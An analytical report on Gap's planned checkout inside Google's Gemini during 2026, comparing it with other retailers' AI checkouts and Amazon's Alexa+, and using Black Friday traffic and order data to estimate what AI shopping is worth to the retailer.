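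Whether Gap gains from the Gemini checkout depends on how many of the buyers there would otherwise have bought on its website. Suppose, as an invented example, that an order brings $25 of profit in either place, plus $10 from later purchases if it is placed on the website but only $4 if it is placed in Gemini. The website order is then worth $35 and the Gemini order $29, so if all these customers moved to Gemini, Gap would need about 21% more orders to break even. Gap comes out well ahead if most Gemini buyers would never have visited the website, but it loses money if more than about 83% of them would have bought there anyway, even if sales in Gemini look strong.

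Gap could test the "Buy" button's effect by showing it to some shoppers and only a link to others, but Google controls the screen and would have to cooperate. Gap can remove the button fairly easily by taking the `native_commerce` attribute off a listing, but customers who have grown used to paying through Google may be harder to bring back.

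## April to November 2026: the rollout and the retailers that followed

In March, CNBC reported that Gap expected to launch its checkout "imminently". By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that shoppers could pay for Gap's clothes inside Gemini or AI Mode. It is therefore unclear which of the four brands went first, if any did, and whether Gap has connected its Encore loyalty accounts.

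Gap's latest statement suggests that its Gemini checkout started slowly. The 4 December release described the growth of AI shopping over the Black Friday weekend but did not name Google or Gemini. Gerjets said the company was "still in the early stages of agentic commerce", and the release mentioned new tools for Old Navy and Banana Republic and unnamed "leading technology partners". If Gap had been selling much clothing inside Gemini, the release was an obvious place to report it.

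The checkout may still exist on a small scale. Google lets retailers switch it on for individual products, so Gap could have started with a few items without announcing it. A shopper who saw no "Buy" button for Old Navy jeans in Gemini could infer very little about the rest of the range.

Gap does not seem to have dropped the plan. In October, *GapのAI戦略・エージェント型コマースとは* (ネットショップ担当者フォーラム, 2026), the Japanese edition of a Digital Commerce 360 article, listed UCP support among Gap's current AI projects. UCP support alone doesn't show that the checkout was open.

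### What Gap told investors

On 28 May, two months after the announcement, Dickson described the Gemini partnership to investors as a way to extend discovery. He called it "recently announced" and gave no launch date, according to Gap Inc.'s published copy of his prepared remarks. He promised more details about the company's technology "in the coming quarters".

Dickson's prepared remarks on the next call, on 27 August, did not mention Gemini or AI. Gap Inc. (2026) published them without the analysts' questions, so the subject may have come up later in the call. Dickson mainly had to explain a 4% fall in Old Navy's comparable sales, which leave out the effect of opening and closing stores. About three percentage points of the fall came from women's summer clothes that customers didn't want. Old Navy had also attracted fewer shoppers than expected, which Dickson blamed on its marketing.

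An assistant that suggests Old Navy to people who haven't named a brand could in theory help with this second problem, and Gerjets made a similar argument in March. Dickson instead described a denim campaign with the rapper Cardi B and a series of videos with the YouTube star MrBeast. The choice makes sense given Old Navy's size. Its sales were $2.0 billion in the first quarter, so one percentage point is about $20 million, or roughly 330,000 orders of $60 each. A celebrity campaign might bring in that many orders within a few months, but a checkout that was new or still in testing could not.

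Gap reported its third-quarter results on 19 November. Howland (2026) reported in *Warm weather thwarts Old Navy recovery, as Gap continues to shine* that warm weather had held back Old Navy's recovery, while the Gap brand's comparable sales grew for the twelfth straight quarter. Athleta's sales fell 14% to $220 million, and Gap lowered its sales and profit forecasts for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Gap Appoints Ashley Kechter to Lead Athleta, Cuts Fiscal 2026 Outlook* (2026). These figures can't show whether the checkout was running, because even a successful trial in Gemini would have been too small to see in them.

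### The October shopping tools

On 5 October 2026, at the start of San Francisco Tech Week, Gerjets unveiled several AI shopping tools. Gap had opened its first online store 30 years earlier, and Gap Inc. presented the tools as the next stage of online shopping.

Old Navy and Banana Republic each introduced a conversational tool that suggests products. A customer might ask for something to wear to both an outdoor wedding and the office, which is hard to express with filters for colour and size. Gap said that the tools make recommendations but did not say that they could place orders, although the press called them shopping agents.

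Gap said the tools would supplement the search boxes, filters and product grids of ordinary online shopping. The tools therefore appear to be part of the brands' own websites, where customers would use Gap's usual cart and checkout, although Gap did not say so explicitly.

The Gap brand also began working with Alta Daily, a styling app that puts together outfits to suit a person's taste and shows the clothes, including Gap's, on an avatar of the user. Gap Inc.'s products also appear on Daydream, a fashion search service where people describe what they want in everyday language. Customers could get recommendations from both services from that day, according to *Gap unveils AI-assisted shopping, three decades after its first website* (Howland, 2026).

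Gap did not say where customers pay after finding something on Alta Daily or Daydream. It described discovering clothes there but announced no new checkout with either company, so both probably send buyers to Gap's website. Those buyers would then be AI-referred visitors, like people who follow a link from ChatGPT.

Howland wrote that the new tools were for all of Gap Inc.'s brands. The heading of the company's release listed Old Navy, Gap and Banana Republic. The release included nothing specifically for Athleta, the brand with the steepest fall in sales, although Athleta's clothes may be among those on Daydream.

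These tools make Gap somewhat less dependent on Google for reaching customers through AI. None of them appears to need Google's checkout, and the ones on Gap's own websites let Gap see what shoppers ask for, which Google sees when they ask Gemini instead. If hundreds of people ask Old Navy for jeans with longer legs, Old Navy can see that demand and perhaps make more of them.

A tool on Old Navy's website helps only people who are already there, and part of Old Navy's trouble in the summer was that too few people visited. Alta Daily and Daydream can introduce Gap to new customers, but they are specialist fashion services with far fewer users than the Gemini app, which has a billion a month. Gap still needs the large assistants to reach people who start with a general question about what to wear.

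Gap may also depend on Google for the underlying technology, since it already has an agreement to use Google Cloud's AI tools. Gap did not say whose AI models run the Old Navy and Banana Republic tools. If the models are Google's, Gap has gained control over the conversation and the checkout but still pays Google for them.

In March, Gap Inc. wrote of products "ready for seamless checkout" in AI services. At the October launch, it wrote that it "continues to explore agentic commerce". Gerjets still expected AI to "help act on [customers'] behalf" over time, but described this as something Gap was preparing for. The change in wording may mean that the checkout was taking longer than planned, or that Gap was being cautious in a general statement about its future.

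### Other retailers join Google's checkout

Google's checkout kept spreading in the meantime. It had opened to American shoppers on 11 February with Etsy and Wayfair as its first sellers, according to PYMNTS's *Google Launches Agentic Commerce With Etsy and Wayfair* (2026). Google said at the time that hundreds of retailers, payment companies and technology companies had asked about using UCP.

| Date in 2026 | Retailers or brands | Status |
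|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Etsy, Wayfair | Open in the United States |
| 24 March | Old Navy, Gap, Banana Republic, Athleta | Announced without a date |
| 20 May | Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair, Fenty, Steve Madden | "Soon", through Google's Universal Cart |
| 24 September | Coach, Kate Spade | Open in Gemini and AI Mode |
| 4 November | lululemon, Simons, Shoppers Drug Mart | Open in Canada |

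Google's May list concerned the Universal Cart, which keeps products from different shops together as the shopper moves between Google's services. The list included Wayfair even though people could already buy its furniture in Gemini, so "soon" did not mean that a company had no checkout there yet. Google also presented the names as examples. Gap's absence is therefore only a weak sign that its checkout was not ready.

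Google said in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* that the cart would come to Search and Gemini in the United States "this summer", but it was still reaching users in October. Retailers that planned to sell through the cart had to finish their own work and also wait for Google.

In the same May announcement, Google said it would bring the checkout to shopping ads on YouTube and let people pay in instalments through Affirm or Klarna. Both could suit clothing companies, since someone watching a video about autumn coats could buy one from the ad, and a family buying school clothes could spread the cost.

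Tapestry, the American group that owns Coach and Kate Spade, is the clearest case of a large fashion company that went from plans to sales. *Tapestry to sell via Google's Gemini app, AI Mode* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reported that shoppers could buy the two brands' products in Gemini and AI Mode by 24 September. Gap had announced its plans six months earlier but still had no confirmed launch by then.

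Coach and Kate Spade are best known for handbags, however, and a handbag is much easier to sell in a chat than a pair of jeans. It may come in four colours, but the buyer doesn't need to know a waist size or leg length. The retailer has fewer versions to list in its product feed, and the customer has one less reason to return the bag. Tapestry's launch shows that a large fashion group can connect its systems to Google's checkout, but not that people will buy fitted clothes there.

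The Canadian launch on 4 November is a closer comparison because it included lululemon, whose leggings and other fitted sportswear compete directly with Gap's Athleta brand. The department store Simons, the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart and some Shopify merchants also joined, according to *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026). Gap sells clothes in Canada too, but Quintet did not name it among the first sellers.

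Payment works as it does in the United States. Google said it would work with Canadian retailers "over the coming months" on features such as applying loyalty rewards at checkout. That statement is some of the best available evidence on whether Gap has linked Encore to Gemini. Google had promoted account linking in the United States in March, so American retailers may be further ahead. But if rewards were still missing from a November launch, Gap probably could not have added them quickly on its own.

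Google supported the Canadian launch with its own research, which found that 59% of holiday shoppers there planned to use an AI tool to help them shop. That figure includes people who only want gift ideas or a price comparison, so it is very weak evidence of how many would pay inside a chat.

Loblaw, the Canadian grocery company that owns Shoppers Drug Mart, announced on 27 February that people would be able to buy health and beauty products and clothes in AI Mode and Gemini, according to CCentral's *Loblaw partners with Google to allow customers to shop through AI Mode* (2026). Shoppers Drug Mart's checkout opened 250 days later. On 4 December, 255 days had passed since Gap's announcement, so Gap's wait was not unusually long. But Loblaw had to wait for Google to open the checkout in Canada, whereas the checkout was already running in the United States when Gap announced its plan. Gap's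 delay is therefore more likely to come from its own systems, Google's selection of merchants or a decision to hold back.

No large fashion company seems to have publicly refused Google's checkout. That is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because a retailer that isn't interested has little reason to say so. Some companies limit their involvement, like the retailers Axios described in March that kept payment on their own sites. The Universal Cart also lets retailers do this, so they have less need to refuse outright.

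### Amazon uses the same formats for Alexa+

Amazon, one of Google's largest competitors, also uses UCP. Its voice assistant Alexa+ can buy products from other companies' shops, and Amazon tells those companies' developers to build the connection with UCP's formats. Amazon's guide for them, last updated on 19 August 2026, uses the April version of the standard, as Google's guide does.

The profile and the checkout session work much as they do in Gemini, but Alexa+ reads the retailer's profile at sign-up and checks it again from time to time, so the two sides don't have to compare profiles with every request.

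The main difference is payment, which Amazon handles in two ways. In the first, the customer pays with a card from an Amazon wallet, and Amazon sends the retailer a token that only the retailer can decrypt. The retailer must first join Amazon Pay. In the second, the customer links a store account to Alexa+ and chooses a card that the store already has on file. The retailer sends Alexa+ the card's brand and last digits, and Alexa+ sends back an identifier for the chosen card.

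The second method would suit Gap well because the linked account would let it recognise Encore members during the purchase. Gap left that for later in its March plan for Gemini. It has not announced plans to sell through Alexa+.

Amazon tells developers that they can reuse most of this work, including the session code and profile structure, with other assistants that support UCP. They have to replace the payment part. Retailers therefore save some work, but less than a common standard suggests. If Gap had finished its connection to Google, it could reuse much of the code for Alexa+, but it would still need to set up Amazon's payment methods and test every step again.

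This gives retailers a little more bargaining power. If Google introduced a commission or moved unpaid recommendations further down the page, a retailer could reuse most of its UCP work with another assistant. The strength of that threat depends on how many customers the other assistant has, and Amazon's guide gives no sales figures and names no participating retailers. Amazon would also be an awkward alternative for Gap because it sells a lot of clothing itself.

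Amazon uses an open standard to let Alexa+ buy from other retailers, but it is more restrictive about letting other companies' assistants buy from its own shop. In September it blocked Meta's Muse assistant from completing purchases there, as Quintet noted.

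## Black Friday 2026: what the sales figures show

The only sales data Gap has published on AI shopping cover the five days from Thanksgiving (26 November 2026) to Cyber Monday (30 November). Its American websites received nearly eight times as many visits from AI platforms as a year earlier. According to Gap Inc., these visitors bought more often than others, made larger purchases and brought in around 13% more revenue per visit. Visits from AI platforms were still "a small portion" of all traffic.

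The figures cover only Gap's own websites and exclude purchases made inside Gemini, for which Gap gave no figure. Walmart's conversion rate in ChatGPT, which did cover purchases paid for in a chat, pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Gap also left out the conversion rate and the average purchase, which multiply together to give revenue per visit. Since both were above normal and revenue per visit was 13% higher, neither can have been more than about 13% above normal. For example, if AI-referred visitors bought 8% more often and spent 5% more each time, their revenue per visit would be about 13% higher (1.08 × 1.05 = 1.134). On a website where 3% of ordinary visits end in a purchase, at most about 3.4% of AI-referred visits would.

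### What a 13% difference could be worth

Gap didn't publish the share of visits that came from AI platforms, so suppose it was 1%. Out of 100,000 visits, 99,000 ordinary ones bring in $2.00 each and 1,000 AI-referred ones bring in $2.26 each. The website takes in $200,260, of which $2,260, or 1.13%, comes from the AI-referred visits.

How much of that Gap gained depends on what those 1,000 visitors would have done without an assistant.

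| Without AI assistants | Online revenue | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 come anyway and bring in $2.26 each | $200,260 | None |
| All 1,000 come anyway and bring in the usual $2.00 | $200,000 | 0.13% |
| Half come anyway and bring in the usual $2.00 | $199,000 | 0.63% |
| None come | $198,000 | 1.14% |

Gap sold about $1.3 billion of clothes online in each of the first two quarters of the year. A gain of 0.13% on that amount would be about $1.7 million a quarter, and a gain of 1.14% would be about $15 million. If the real share of visits were half a percent, the gains would be roughly half as large.

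Some evidence from other shops suggests that assistants bring in new customers. *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Shopify's merchants sold more than $18 billion of goods from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, up 24%. Orders through AI were 6.6 times last year's number, and the share of first-time buyers among them was about twice as high as in other channels (Media Innovation, *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に*, 2026). But those buyers might have found the same shops through a search engine. Many of Shopify's merchants are also small companies that few people know, whereas Gap already had around 40 million loyalty members.

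The 13% advantage may also change with returns, because Gap published its figures four days after Cyber Monday, too early for most of them. Retailers expected customers to return an average of 19.3% of online purchases in 2025. If ordinary online shoppers return that share, the advantage would disappear if AI-referred shoppers returned about 29%. If the assistant's help in choosing led them to return less than other shoppers, the advantage would grow.

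### Why these visitors may be readier to buy

An assistant can raise Gap's conversion rate without increasing its sales, because it filters out some people before they reach the website. For example, 100 people might want to know whether Gap has black jeans for them. If they use a search engine, all 100 open Gap's website and three each buy a pair, a conversion rate of 3%. If they ask an assistant, 60 learn enough to rule Gap out, perhaps because the jeans cost too much. The other 40 click the link and the same three buy, so the conversion rate is 7.5%.

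Shoppers who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases had bigger budgets and expected to spend 46% more than average, according to PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026). AI may not be the cause, because people who use it heavily may also have more to spend. The same may be true of the larger orders from people who use Walmart's Sparky.

Filtering can't fully explain the figures, though. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that on Cyber Monday, people who reached American shops from an AI source spent 94% more time browsing than other visitors and looked at 47% more pages. A shopper who had already chosen a product in the chat would need only a page or two. The longer visits fit better with Shopify's (2026) survey of 18,000 consumers in nine markets, which describes people who use AI to widen their options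 and hold out for the specific product they want.

Adobe's comparison group includes people who arrive from social media, email and paid search, many of whom tap on a promotion and leave within seconds. Compared with that group, almost anyone who has typed a question about jeans will seem likely to buy.

### Adobe's figures and Gap's

Adobe sells analytics software that many online shops use to count their visitors. Its holiday data draw on more than a trillion visits to American retail websites and cover 18 product categories. Adobe identifies AI traffic by clicks on links, so it misses shoppers who read a recommendation in ChatGPT and then type the shop's address. Sugue (2026) reported Adobe's figures for September, before the holiday rush, in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*.

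| AI-referred visits compared with other visits | Gap's US websites, 26–30 November | US retail websites, Cyber Monday | US retail websites, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | Higher, no figure | 72% higher | 90% higher |
| Revenue per visit | About 13% higher | 103% higher | 83% higher |
| Average purchase | Larger, no figure | About 18% larger | About 4% smaller |

(The last row for American retail as a whole follows from the two above it. On Cyber Monday, for example, 2.03 ÷ 1.72 is about 1.18.)

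AI-referred visitors were worth about twice as much as others across American retail, but only 13% more at Gap. The mix of shops could explain part of the difference. Suppose a laptop shop earns $10 per visit and a clothing shop $2, and AI-referred visitors spend the same as everyone else in each. If half of the AI-referred visits go to the laptop shop but only a fifth of the others do, the AI-referred visits bring in $6.00 on average and the others $3.60, a difference of 67%. Electronics brought in $4.2 billion on Cyber Monday and clothes $2.9 billion, and people have good reason to ask an assistant to compare laptops.

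Gap's figure avoids most of this problem because it compares visitors to one company's websites. It still combines four brands, so AI-referred visitors would spend more on average if a larger share of them went to Banana Republic instead of the cheaper Old Navy. Gap's other visitors may also be unusually good customers, such as loyalty members who buy children's clothes every month. It is harder for AI-referred visitors to outspend that group than to outspend people who tapped an advertisement by mistake.

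Gap's AI traffic grew much faster than the market's. Adobe counted 91% more AI-referred visits on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, and Salesforce, which sells software to online shops, put the US increase at 67% (The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026)). But Adobe's two-year increase was 1,373%, or 14.7 times as many visits as in 2024. Dividing 14.7 by 1.91 shows that visits in 2025 were about 7.7 times those in 2024. Gap's increase in 2026 nearly matches the market's a year earlier, so the company may have been catching up. Gap also started working with Alta Daily and Daydream in October, and if it counts them as AI platforms, its 2026 total includes visits from sources it did not have in 2025.

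Salesforce also compared brands that have their own AI assistants, as Old Navy and Banana Republic now do, with brands that don't. Before the holiday week, it said sales were growing seven times as fast at the brands with assistants, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元，AI及智能体将影响758亿美元销售* (2026). Afterwards, it put the advantage at 69% over "traditional retailers" (The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026)). If sales at the other shops grew by 5%, the first claim would mean growth of 35% and the second about 8.5%. The two claims may compare different groups or periods, but a measure that varies this much is a poor guide to what Gap's new tools are worth. Companies that add an assistant early may also be better run or already growing faster.

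### Orders that AI systems placed

The closest published measure of Google's checkout comes from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders that an AI system completed at merchants in the company's network, including purchases through UCP, the protocol behind Google's checkout. It leaves out shoppers who only clicked through from an assistant.

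| AI system | Share of these orders, 23–29 November | Average order, September to November | Where it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | The shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | The shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | ACP |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | The shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | The shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | UCP |

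Google's small share may reflect where its checkout works rather than whether shoppers like it. Google can take an order only from a shop that has connected to UCP, while Muse fills in the forms on a shop's ordinary pages as a person would. Muse's arrival in September quickly reduced the two protocols' share of AI orders, from 85% in the week of 7 September to 20% in the week of 23 November. The number of protocol orders probably still more than tripled, because total AI orders grew sixteenfold over roughly the same period.

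Agents like Muse could affect Gap's own figures. When an agent opens Old Navy's website to buy something, the site may record a visit, and that visit is far more likely to end in a purchase than a person's. It is unclear whether Gap counts such visits as AI-referred.

Forter found 197 times as many AI orders over the holiday weekend as in the previous year's peak season. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) still puts them at only about one order in 6,150. If Google's 2% share applied to that count, its checkout would have taken about one order in 300,000. This estimate is rough because the two figures may describe different sets of shops. A shop that had switched on Google's button would also get a larger share of its orders through it than this average, which includes shops without the button.

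Stripe recorded only $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period in 2025, so the agents' share was about 0.05%, or slightly less if total payments grew. Manic's ratio of one order in 6,150 gives a similar result. An AI order on Forter's network was worth about 2.2 times as much as a direct purchase, so that ratio would be about 0.04% of sales by value.

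Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who tried it seemed to come back. In *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consulting group Accenture Song, put agents' share of American purchases over the weekend at under 1% and thought it could reach 10% next year. Stripe's figure is far below 1%. If it is typical, agents' share would have to grow about two hundredfold in a year to meet Oteh's forecast. Forter saw growth close to that in the past year, but it started from almost nothing, which makes such growth much easier.

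### Whether shoppers want to pay there

In surveys, many more people take advice from AI than would let it handle their money. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a survey in which 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them.

The second question is about something that requires more trust than Gap's plan. In Gemini, the shopper sees the price and confirms the order, so some of the other 77% might be comfortable with it. But people who trust a system in principle may never use it, and Stripe's figures suggest that very few did over Black Friday.

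In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 78% trusted the recommendations they got from AI and 37% had tried a personal AI agent, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. Those who had tried an agent had not necessarily paid through one, since most of what these agents do is unrelated to shopping. Gap would learn more from asking people whether they would buy trousers inside Gemini without seeing its website, and then checking how many did.

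### Gap's third quarter

Gap's company-wide results for the quarter that ended on 31 October can't show how the Gemini checkout affected Black Friday sales, because they predate that weekend. Net sales rose 2% to $4.011 billion and comparable sales were flat, according to EconoTimes. Net income rose from $236 million to $311 million. Comparable sales grew 9% at the Gap brand, were flat at Old Navy and fell 15% at Athleta, while Banana Republic's total sales fell 3% to $449 million.

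Gap lowered its forecast for the year. It expects net sales to be about flat, instead of growing by 1% to 1.5%, and adjusted earnings of $2.29 to $2.34 per share, down from $2.35 to $2.45. Dickson said that warm weather had delayed purchases in October and early November and that demand improved once temperatures dropped. *Gap lowers outlook as warmer weather weighs on clothing demand* (Broderick, 2026) also described shoppers as less excited about buying clothes for the holidays than in earlier years.

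These figures could easily hide the effect of a successful checkout. If online orders were again 35% of net sales, as in the second quarter, 1% of them would be worth about $14 million. Gap rounds its sales growth to whole percentages, so "2%" could mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, a range of about $39 million. The cut to the annual forecast is larger still, roughly $150 million to $230 million on yearly sales of about $15 billion.

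The differences in sales between the brands are weak evidence of the checkout's effect. Gap planned the same checkout for all four brands, so it is unlikely to explain why one grew by 9% and another shrank by 15%. The Gap brand's twelve straight quarters of growth also began more than two years before the Gemini announcement.

The fourth-quarter results will include Black Friday, but they will be just as hard to interpret. Ewen (2026) reports in *Black Friday and Cyber Monday apparel spending driven by deep discounts* that clothing shops entered the weekend with too much stock after a slow autumn and cut prices further to sell it. If Gap's sales rise, lower prices and colder weather will be more likely explanations than the Gemini checkout.
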